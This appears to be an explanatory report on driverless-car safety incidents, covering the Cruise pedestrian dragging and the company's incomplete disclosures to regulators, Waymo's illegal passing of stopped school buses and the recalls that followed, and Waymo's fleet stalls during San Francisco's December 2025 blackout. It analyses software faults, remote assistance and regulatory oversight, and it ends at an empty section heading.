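The robotaxi started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Its response to a collision depended on what it had hit and which side of the car was hit. The software had lost track of the pedestrian, but as a precaution it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person.

The car's software recorded the frontal impact as a side impact because the woman was so close that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was programmed to reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in the outermost lane, away from traffic. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so it tried to move over. The car would probably have stayed still if either the software had identified the side of the impact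 correctly or the map had been right.

The car stopped only because the woman's body obstructed a wheel and the software eventually treated the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its cameras had her lower legs in view throughout, but the software never identified them.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed. Koopman describes the problem as a functional insufficiency, meaning the system can work as designed and still be inadequate for the situation. Cruise's designers had defined a safe stop by where the car was and did not require the software to establish where the victim was, even though pulling over reduces risk only if nobody is under the car.

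Remote assistance came too late to help. The car sent a request for guidance but didn't wait for a response, and it was already moving when staff in Arizona connected, within five seconds of the impact.

### What crash rates would have shown

According to Quinn Emanuel, this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. At the benchmark rate used for Waymo, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.7 such crashes over that distance. The comparison is rough because the mix of cities differs, but one such crash in five million miles is unremarkable. The count would have been the same if the car had stayed where it first stopped, because the dragging made this crash worse but did not add another.

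The risk from this fault is the product of two numbers:

draggings per mile = people trapped under the car per mile × probability that the car then moves

Millions of uneventful miles show that a person rarely ends up under a car, but they can't be used to estimate how likely the car is to respond wrongly when that happens, because the car never met the situation. That probability could be close to 1 without affecting the crash rate until somebody ends up under a car. A larger fleet will also meet such situations more often, and Waymo's cars now cover five million miles in a matter of weeks.

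To find a fault like this in advance, engineers have to work out what could go wrong at each step and what the car must know before it acts, then test the dangerous cases. Koopman recommends this kind of hazard analysis and argues that a car throwing a pedestrian into the next lane is quite foreseeable, although Cruise employees still called the scenario an "insane hypothetical" after it had happened.

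### What Cruise told officials

Cruise's leaders spent the first night trying to correct news reports that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer posted in the company's crisis channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees attended a meeting at 6 a.m. that discussed it. Cruise then briefed several groups that day, with very different results:

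| Audience | What Cruise showed or sent | Whether it disclosed the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A video that ended before the dragging | No. It said the car had come to "a complete stop" |
| NHTSA | A video that kept freezing, then a full copy within three hours | Not in the meeting or the first two written reports |
| California DMV | Disputed; a full copy on October 13 | No |
| CPUC | The full video on October 19 | Its written answers mentioned only the pull-over |
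| City police, fire and transport officials | The full video, several times | Yes, when they asked |

Notes from a call to prepare for the NHTSA meeting described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue". Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself" and to answer any questions. But the presenter had a poor internet connection, and paused the video after the impact and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise told the regulators what they had missed.

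The company then filed its one-day crash report, which left out the dragging even though the Standing General Order calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise had assigned the report to a paralegal who didn't know about the dragging, but a deputy general counsel and the communications director had to approve the text. In the ten-day report, Cruise said there were no updates.

Cruise and the DMV still disagree about how much of the video Cruise played at their meeting. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended said they had played all of it. One interviewee said that someone remarked after the meeting that "we dodged a bullet". A forensic search of the presenter's computer couldn't settle the matter.

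Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. The best evidence for this finding is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video before filing the one-day report, which a company planning a cover-up would be unlikely to do. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators. In November 2024, Cruise also admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The firm's conclusion therefore looks too generous. It was harsher about Cruise's dealings with the press, finding that the company kept giving reporters the "complete stop" statement for hours after senior communications staff knew it was wrong.

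### Suspension, penalties and withdrawal

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose the second movement. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. In early November it recalled 950 vehicles for a software update that it said would have kept the car still on October 2. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

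The official penalties were small for a company of Cruise's size. It paid $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine under its agreement with prosecutors, and $112,500 to settle with the CPUC. The pedestrian reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million.

In December 2024, General Motors (GM) stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to build the business. GM did not cite the crash, but by then Cruise had gone more than a year without carrying passengers in driverless cars, while Waymo had kept expanding.

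### Testing Koopman's lessons

Koopman recommends that the software keep a car that may have hit someone in place until a person has checked. He suspects that Cruise made its cars pull over immediately because of complaints about blocked lanes, though the investigators' reports don't confirm this. Waiting is also risky, especially on a highway, where another vehicle may hit the stopped car. On a city street with a 25 mph limit, a short wait is clearly better than moving without checking. California still wants stopped vehicles out of active lanes, so clearing the road can still conflict with protecting a victim.

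A remote check also depends on what the remote staff can see. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise's remote staff classified this crash as a minor collision, and that the internal investigation couldn't establish exactly what they saw that evening. Someone who believed the collision was minor might have approved the pull-over.

Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too soon. A safety driver would very probably have prevented the dragging, but Waymo's injury record makes this a weak argument against driverless operation in general. It better supports requiring companies, before they remove the driver, to show how their cars behave after a crash.

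Other lessons concern safety culture, meaning how a company treats danger when dealing with it is inconvenient. Many companies have a safety management system, a set of routines for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and checking that the remedies work. General Motors had cited Cruise's system in its annual report. On the day after the crash, engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". That was the wrong test, because a good average is weak evidence about a fault that appears only when someone is under the car.

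Cruise's emergency response was also poor. Its staff abandoned the crisis plan as "too manually intensive". A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that night, but the information didn't reach the company's leaders. A bystander called 911, and there is no sign that anyone at Cruise did. A software update would not fix these failures. The extent of the problems before the crash is less certain, because neither investigation covered Cruise's safety processes.

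Koopman wants companies to volunteer bad news. Doing so would have served Cruise better, but its leaders kept quiet because they feared more bad press, and other companies will face the same temptation. A Stanford CIS commentary (2024) on Cruise's promises to "rebuild" trust makes the related point that being trusted is different from being trustworthy.

Regulators therefore need evidence that they can check for themselves. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching video it had requested, according to SFist (2024). City officials knew about the dragging by the afternoon of October 3, but they had no authority over robotaxis. The DMV, which had that authority, learned of the dragging from another government agency.

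### Reporting rules after the crash

The most direct changes applied only to Cruise. The consent order required the company to produce a plan for complying with the Standing General Order and to file extra reports for two years, including on traffic violations and software updates. Cruise also had to meet with NHTSA every quarter, according to Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024).

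The federal order already required companies to describe what happened after a crash, so Cruise's omission violated it. NHTSA's 2025 amendment to the order reduced the reporting of minor crashes. California's rules did have a gap. Cruise concluded that it didn't have to file the DMV's collision form, because the form applied to vehicles on a testing permit and this car was operating under a deployment permit.

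Regulators need the full recording to tell whether a car moved after hitting someone, because the extra figures California has collected since 2026 can't show this. On October 10, eight days after the crash, the DMV asked Cruise for a recording running from 60 seconds before the impact until police told the remote operator to disable the car.

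## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

From September 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, mainly in Austin, Texas. There were no known collisions. Waymo changed its software and filed a recall, but the violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked.

### What the law requires

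American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the driver's side. While a bus displays them, other drivers must stop and stay stopped. In every state, this applies to traffic in both directions on a two-lane road without a median, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). State laws differ for four-lane roads and roads with medians.

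A driverless car can't rely on its map to know when to stop for a school bus, because a bus may stop almost anywhere and the duty to wait depends on what the bus is doing. The car must also know the road layout and the state's law. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo about cars that passed a bus while it was preparing to load, loading or finishing, or while its stop arm was still out. From a side street, a car may be unable to see the bus's lights or stop arm.

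Even after the road looks clear, a car cannot legally go round a stopped school bus as it would a parked van, because a child may be about to walk out from in front of the bus. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district, said Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

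### From a video in Atlanta to a recall

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, steered briefly right to avoid the corner of the bus, turned left across the front of the bus and drove along its entire left side. It passed near children getting off the bus and went past the stop arm and the crossing arm, a bar at the front that keeps children from walking too close to the bus.

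Waymo said the bus partly blocked the driveway and the car couldn't see the lights or stop sign, according to TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. That may explain why the car set off, but not why it continued past the extended stop arm.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17 based on a single media report. It reasoned that similar incidents had very probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

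Waymo had meanwhile noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a software release dated August 20, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

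| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August 20 release widely |
| September 22 | A Waymo slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeds, the first event Waymo traces to the defect |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
| November 5–17 | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
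| December 10 | Waymo files recall 25E084, covering 3,067 driving systems |

Waymo doesn't say where the September 22 event happened, so it may be the Atlanta case. The company linked the defect to 12 traffic citations, all between September 25 and November 14, and to no collisions.

The school districts counted more violations. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) listed 19 between the start of the school year and November 20, an average of 1.5 a week, in its letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. School Transportation News reported that Austin's total had reached 24 by mid-January. Atlanta's schools told Blad of nine violations since May 2025, although Reuters later put the figure at six. If any of Atlanta's nine happened before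 the August release, the defect Waymo recalled can't have been the only cause.

Five of the violations in Austin came after Waymo assured the school district, in a letter on November 5, that the updates were in place. This was premature, because Waymo had only begun installing the updates that day. Some of the cars may still have been running the old software, so the five violations are weaker evidence against the updates than they appear.

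### How a software recall works

A recall usually begins when the manufacturer decides that its product has a safety defect. At Waymo, the Field Safety Committee handled the immediate response and the Safety Board later made the formal decision. The company then had to file a report with NHTSA that described the defect, the risk, the number of vehicles, the remedy and how the company had learned of the defect.

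NHTSA can press a company to reach that decision. On November 24, Tanya Topka, who heads its defects office, emailed Waymo about the Austin letter. She asked whether Waymo had stopped running at school times, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned to file a recall for that fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, Waymo's board decided to file one. Waymo called the recall voluntary, which is true in the sense that NHTSA had not ordered it.

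In an ordinary car recall, the manufacturer notifies owners to bring their vehicles in for repair. Waymo owns all the affected cars and had finished updating them more than three weeks before it filed the recall, so it had no other owners to notify and no updates left to install. The cars stayed on the road, as ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* reported. In practice, the recall put Waymo's account of the defect and its remedy on the public record, where others could compare it with the cars' later behavior.

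NHTSA does not test a fix before the company releases it, but it can demand information. On December 3, it asked Waymo for video of each incident, the role of remote assistance, every relevant software change since March 2020, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. A company that fails to answer faces penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

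If failures continue after a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 19V-293 Post Remedy Failures* (2025) closed one such query into a 2019 recall and listed 63 reports. A robotaxi has no private owner to complain to the agency, so evidence about its failures has to come from the company or other people on the road. In Austin, the evidence came largely from cameras that the school district had installed on all 519 of its buses in 2024.

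### Why one fix was not enough

The August fault was a regression, in which a software change breaks something that used to work. It came from the way a new prediction method, presumably meant as an improvement, interacted with the existing priority-vehicle feature. In the November fix, Waymo gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of another vehicle's way.

Developers try to catch such faults with regression testing, which runs each new version through situations that earlier versions handled correctly. A useful test would run until the bus had retracted its stop arm and turned off its lights, and would fail the car if it moved before then. The August release could have passed a test that checked only whether the car stopped and avoided a collision, because its cars often did stop and hit nobody. Waymo reports "successful validation" of its fix but doesn't describe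 the tests.

In early December, the Austin district offered its buses and a parking lot for further testing. Waymo brought two cars, and they tested for four hours with seven district buses from different manufacturers. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed.

A short test like this can miss a rare fault. Suppose a car wrongly passes one bus in 500, and the test includes 100 encounters. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − 1/500)^100, or about 82%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would require about 1,500 encounters. Staged encounters can also leave out the conditions that trigger the fault, such as other traffic that the car's software classifies as blocked by the car.

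A violation on January 12, 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was approaching a school bus stopped on the other side of East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes each way and a turning lane. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

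The car had been told that no signals were active, so reordering the software's priorities would not prevent this. The car needed a safer way to handle the answer. For instance, it could have waited for a second opinion before acting on a "No" about a school bus, though this would have caused a short delay. *School Bus Fleet*, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless car companies use remote staff.

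The NTSB later added a March 25 violation to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). It has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The board can recommend changes but cannot enforce them.

### The recall query of November 2026

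On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had updated every affected car. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

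Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential. The public figures from Austin don't show most incidents happening after the fix, since the district already knew of 19 of its 24 violations by November 20. NHTSA has therefore probably seen cases that aren't public, or counted many from after mid-January.

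The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The affected release had been in wide use for about nine weeks when Waymo finished replacing it, and the query came almost a year later. If there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the roughly 36 school weeks that followed, most would have happened after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60%. The later incidents do show that the November update didn't solve the whole problem.

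Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" and has received no school bus citations since March. Bot Mutiny could not check this claim. If true, it is good evidence of progress, because the period includes about 20 school weeks and Austin alone was recording more than one violation a week in autumn 2025. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it. Later updates may have fixed the problem even though the recall remedy Waymo filed did not.

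The query could lead NHTSA to seek a new or wider recall. Waymo has since recalled its cars for a related fault, failing to stay stopped when police signal them to, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

### Are Waymo's cars worse than human drivers?

Blad cites a survey-based estimate that human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year in the United States. On January 12, five human drivers also passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, four of them before the Waymo did. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week and that the company was confident their safety performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers".

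Austin's figures make it doubtful that Waymo's cars matched human drivers around stopped school buses in autumn 2025. The school district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 195 per school week, so Waymo's 1.5 a week was roughly one in 130. To match human drivers, Waymo's cars would have had to make up at least one in 130 of the vehicles that met Austin's school buses.

Their share of traffic was probably much smaller. Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin by June 2026. Americans drive about 26 miles a day per resident, so a city of nearly a million people covers a similar distance in a day. Even if Waymo had driven all its miles within one year, they would have made up only about one in 450 of the miles driven in the city that year, or one in 225 if half of human driving is on freeways and is left out because school buses don't stop there. This is a crude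 estimate, but it suggests that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses more often per mile than people were. A proper comparison needs the number of encounters with stopped buses, which NHTSA has requested.

Waymo also argues that its cars could detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability probably makes an illegal pass less dangerous than one by a distracted driver, but sensors can't detect a child hidden behind the bus. In the Santa Monica crash of January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph but still hit her. Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Even with a faster reaction, the car had too little room to stop. The school bus rule is meant to keep cars out of that position.

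The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the passes were safe. With no collisions in 24 passes, the risk could still be as high as 12% per pass at the 95% confidence level. The actual risk is surely far lower, since very few of the millions of violations by human drivers end in a collision. But because collisions are so rare, a fleet could break the rule for years before crash data revealed a problem, whereas Austin's cameras revealed one within weeks. Violations are therefore worth counting as a separate measure of safety wherever they are recorded.

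The Austin district wanted Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its fixes were sufficient. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that it cited a record of twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers. That record is a reasonable argument against taking the cars off the road for eight hours a day, since human drivers would have made some of those trips instead. It is a weaker argument against a narrower restriction, such as keeping the cars away from bus stops at pick-up times. Waymo did restrict freeway driving in 2026 while it looked for the causes of a different fault, according to a later recall (Waymo, 2026).

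## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many driverless Waymos stopped at junctions when they should have moved, sometimes in the middle of the junction, with their hazard lights flashing.

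Waymo (2026) later gave the CPUC figures that it had at first wanted to keep confidential. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and that, under the commission's definition, needed outside help to end. That is about two stops per car, though some accounts misreported it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo adds that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, and that each stop would have to be reviewed to tell whether the car needed help. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

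The city's transport agency, SFMTA, gave its account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. The timeline below combines both filings with the mayor's text messages, which the San Francisco Chronicle obtained and Mass Transit (2026) reprinted.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
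| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, where a Waymo is blocking traffic, and have to move it |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to Waymo's remote staff rise well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for a call near 7th Street. A stopped Waymo on the way delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking Grant Avenue, where a fire engine is trying to reach a fire |
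| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the same car |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of obstruction than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

Cars remained on the streets after Waymo suspended the service, because they still had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or a parking place. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a manager told a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo had also let trips in progress continue so that riders would reach their destinations. The company had expected the power to return sooner, because PG&E's estimates were too optimistic. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

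### One dark junction, step by step

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Everyone stops, and whoever arrived first goes first. If two drivers arrive together, the one on the left gives way. Before applying this rule, the car's software must establish that the signal is dead, not hidden or washed out by glare. If it mistakes a working signal for a dead one, the car could drive through a red light.

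Even when the software picks the right rule, the car may not get through. Suppose a Waymo arrives from the south, with cars already waiting to the west, north and east and more queuing behind them:

1. The three waiting cars go. The Waymo is next, because it arrived before the cars now at the front of the other queues.
2. The driver to the west has lost track of the order, or thinks the Waymo isn't going, and edges forward.
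3. The Waymo's software predicts that she will go, so the car stays put. She goes, which makes the prediction correct.
4. The driver to the north has just seen the Waymo lose its turn, and does the same.

Each decision to wait is reasonable, but a car that enters the intersection only when nobody else is likely to enter will keep waiting until the queues clear. A human driver usually solves this by creeping forward until somebody yields. Software that predicts other drivers' movements as if its own car had no influence on them can't find this solution, because the others make a gap only once the car starts to move forward. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

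A little extra caution can also lengthen the wait enormously. If other cars enter the junction at random at an average rate of λ per second, and the Waymo needs a gap of g seconds, its average wait is:

(e^(λg) − 1) / λ − g

If traffic is randomly spaced and averages one car every two seconds, a car that accepts a four-second gap waits about 9 seconds on average, while one that needs eight seconds waits about 99. If cars leave the queues at regular intervals of two or three seconds, neither will ever get a long enough gap to go.

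Drivers also settle these situations with nods and waves. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that driving is partly social and that this was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis. That is probably right, but the blackout is weaker evidence for it than the videos suggest. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops happened at dark signals, the cars made more than four crossings for every long stop. Waymo attributes the stops to cars waiting for people to answer their queries.

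Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that its own ride-service cars in the city completed every trip that day. Those cars had human drivers using driver assistance, so the comparison mostly shows that human drivers can get through junctions where the traffic lights are out.

### What the remote staff do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Waymo replied that its agents do not watch the cars continuously. When a car encounters something ambiguous, its software sends a specific question to a pool of agents, and an available agent certified for that type of question takes it. The simplest tasks are checking whether the cabin is clean or occupied, and harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the agent's advice, and the agent cannot steer or brake the car.

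About 70 agents are on duty at any time, half in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. Only staff in the United States handle crashes and calls with the police. Agents answer a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average, and Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of questions before anyone replies. In December, however, a car that asked for confirmation at a traffic light that had lost power waited until an agent handled the request.

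Tesla lets its remote staff take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, to move a car out of a bad position. Waymo has a tool that lets staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has never used it outside training. Remote driving might have cleared some of the blocked streets, though each car would have occupied a person for longer and needed a better connection.

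*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises Waymo for its overseas staff, partly because messages take longer to reach them. The delay is typically 250 milliseconds one way, compared with 150 for the American centres. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. But Waymo's agents give advice and don't drive, and an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a car that has been waiting for several minutes. The report's objection that the overseas agents don't need American driving licences is stronger, since they may have to judge what American traffic law allows. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules.

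All seven companies refused to reveal how often their cars request help. The raw number matters a great deal for judging how many staff a fleet needs in an emergency, though Waymo calls it immaterial to judging its software. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued after the blackout that regulators should control how robotaxi companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

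### Why a large enough staff suddenly wasn't

Waymo had about 3,000 cars in February 2026, or roughly 43 for each agent on duty, according to *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026). That can be plenty of agents on a normal day. The following example uses invented numbers because the real ones are secret.

Suppose each question takes an agent one minute, and questions from the whole fleet keep 40 of the 70 agents busy on average. If the questions are independent, the number of busy agents will vary by about six (√40) either way. The chance of needing more than 70 agents at a given moment is less than one in 100,000.

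A blackout breaks the assumption of independence, because every car in the area has the same question at about the same time. Say 300 cars are in the dark area, and each drives for five minutes before it reaches a signal it is unsure about. If agents answered immediately, these cars would ask about 50 questions a minute. The 30 spare agents can answer only 30. A queue builds up until the waiting slows the questions to the rate at which the agents can answer them:

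cars = answers per minute × minutes per cycle, so 300 = 30 × 10

Each car now spends five minutes of every cycle driving and five standing still, so half of the cars are stationary at any moment, many of them at junctions. With only 100 cars in the area, there would be about 17 questions a minute and hardly any waiting. A fleet can therefore keep moving for hours and then jam within minutes, as Waymo's did at about 5 p.m.

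The real situation was worse than this model, because a waiting car also holds up the traffic behind it. Stanford CIS noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so somebody had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

Either doubling the number of spare agents or halving the number of questions would remove almost all the waiting in this example. Waymo has mainly chosen to reduce the questions. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there don't need to consult anyone at a dark signal, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This is sensible, because when a whole district has lost power, a signal with no light is almost certainly dead, and a person's confirmation adds very little. Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden rises in questions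 about dead signals. Zoox told Markey that it takes robotaxis out of service if its remote staff become too busy.

Waymo's fix works only if the company marks the right area quickly, and it applies only to blackouts. Waymo says it has improved its staffing for large incidents, but at the March hearing it wouldn't say how many people it had added. It also declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county transport authority.

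### Police hand signals

That evening, police officers directed traffic by hand at some of the busiest junctions. Their signals override both the lights and the four-way-stop rule, so a car that can cross dark junctions without hesitation may still respond wrongly to an officer.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles because of how they responded to officers directing traffic. A car might stop for an officer but then enter the junction without permission, according to the recall notice as summarised by the Chinese outlet Jiemian News (2026). The recall followed a collision involving a Waymo that had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

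A traffic light displays its instruction continuously, but an officer may hold up a hand once and then turn away or walk behind a truck. The instruction still applies, so the software has to keep it in memory. But if the officer has left and the car keeps waiting, it will block the junction, as cars did in the blackout. Making the cars more cautious in general can't solve both problems, so the software has to work out whether the reason for stopping still exists.

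The defect affected software from before a September 17 update, and Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6. As with the school buses, Waymo had the fix in place before it filed the recall. Hogan sees the same difficulty in an incident that month, when a Waymo tried to get past a highway patrol's rolling roadblock.

### Does a stopped car do any harm?

Robotaxi companies can reasonably reply that stopping is the safest option in a city when a car's software can't determine how to proceed. Traffic is slow, so other drivers can usually brake or go round, which is much less true on a highway. Waymo told the March hearing that its cars had crossed the 7,000 dark junctions without incident. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and said the cars could have avoided the jams if the company had let them proceed without confirmation.

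The fire department's records list three cases in which a Waymo hindered its crews: the substation fire, the ambulance and the fire near Grant Avenue. That is about one for every 530 long stops. The records are probably incomplete, because crews had more urgent work than reporting these problems. The city documented at least four incidents in which crews had to move the cars themselves, while Waymo knows of two.

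The risk from an isolated stop on an ordinary day is presumably lower than one in 530, because the blackout caused both the stops and many of the emergencies. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58% more than usual, including some for people trapped in elevators. Each stopped car was therefore more likely than usual to be in an emergency crew's way, and the crew was more likely to have another call waiting. The city's 2023 presentation *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* notes that a fire can double in size in a minute. The available records don't show whether the 40-minute delay harmed the ambulance's patient.

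Dealing with a stopped car also takes time. According to SFMTA, firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they try to reach the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the remote staff can't move the car, they may release it to a firefighter, who drives it out of the way. On the night of the blackout, 911 dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. One 911 staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

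San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, counted 42 reports about driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 were about Waymos blocking public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

This had happened before the blackout. During an emergency on June 8, 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response, and it took a text from the mayor to resolve the problem. On March 1, 2026, a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. California's new 30-second limit for answering first responders should reduce the time they spend on hold, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can move the car once the call is answered.

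### When the whole fleet has the same problem

Human drivers also get confused at junctions where the traffic lights are out, but some hesitate while others drive on, so traffic more or less keeps moving. Self-driving cars that run the same software and depend on the same remote staff can all fail at once.

Waymo's cars got stuck again, on a smaller scale, on July 4, 2026. More than 30 stopped in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. There was no blackout, so the December fix didn't help. Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, said the cars sometimes travel in a long line, and if the first can't handle a situation, the rest "turn into paperweights". Waymo replied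 that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup matches.

An earthquake would be a much harder test. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) says the December blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks, which the cars use to reach remote staff. Waymo says a car that loses its connection can still drive to a suitable place and pull over, but that may be difficult for hundreds of cars in streets full of debris and stationary traffic. Waymo's depots can also fail. In December, the company began recalling cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because several of its facilities had lost power.

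SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of each fleet, and to make companies rehearse them with city agencies. It also wants the times and places of long stops made public, because planners need to know where the cars tend to get stuck to prepare for blocked routes. Mayor Daniel Lurie has asked that companies prove before deployment that their cars can handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns. The DMV and the CPUC, not the city, have the authority to impose such conditions.

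## Closed freeway lanes and flooded roads: when the planned route is not usable

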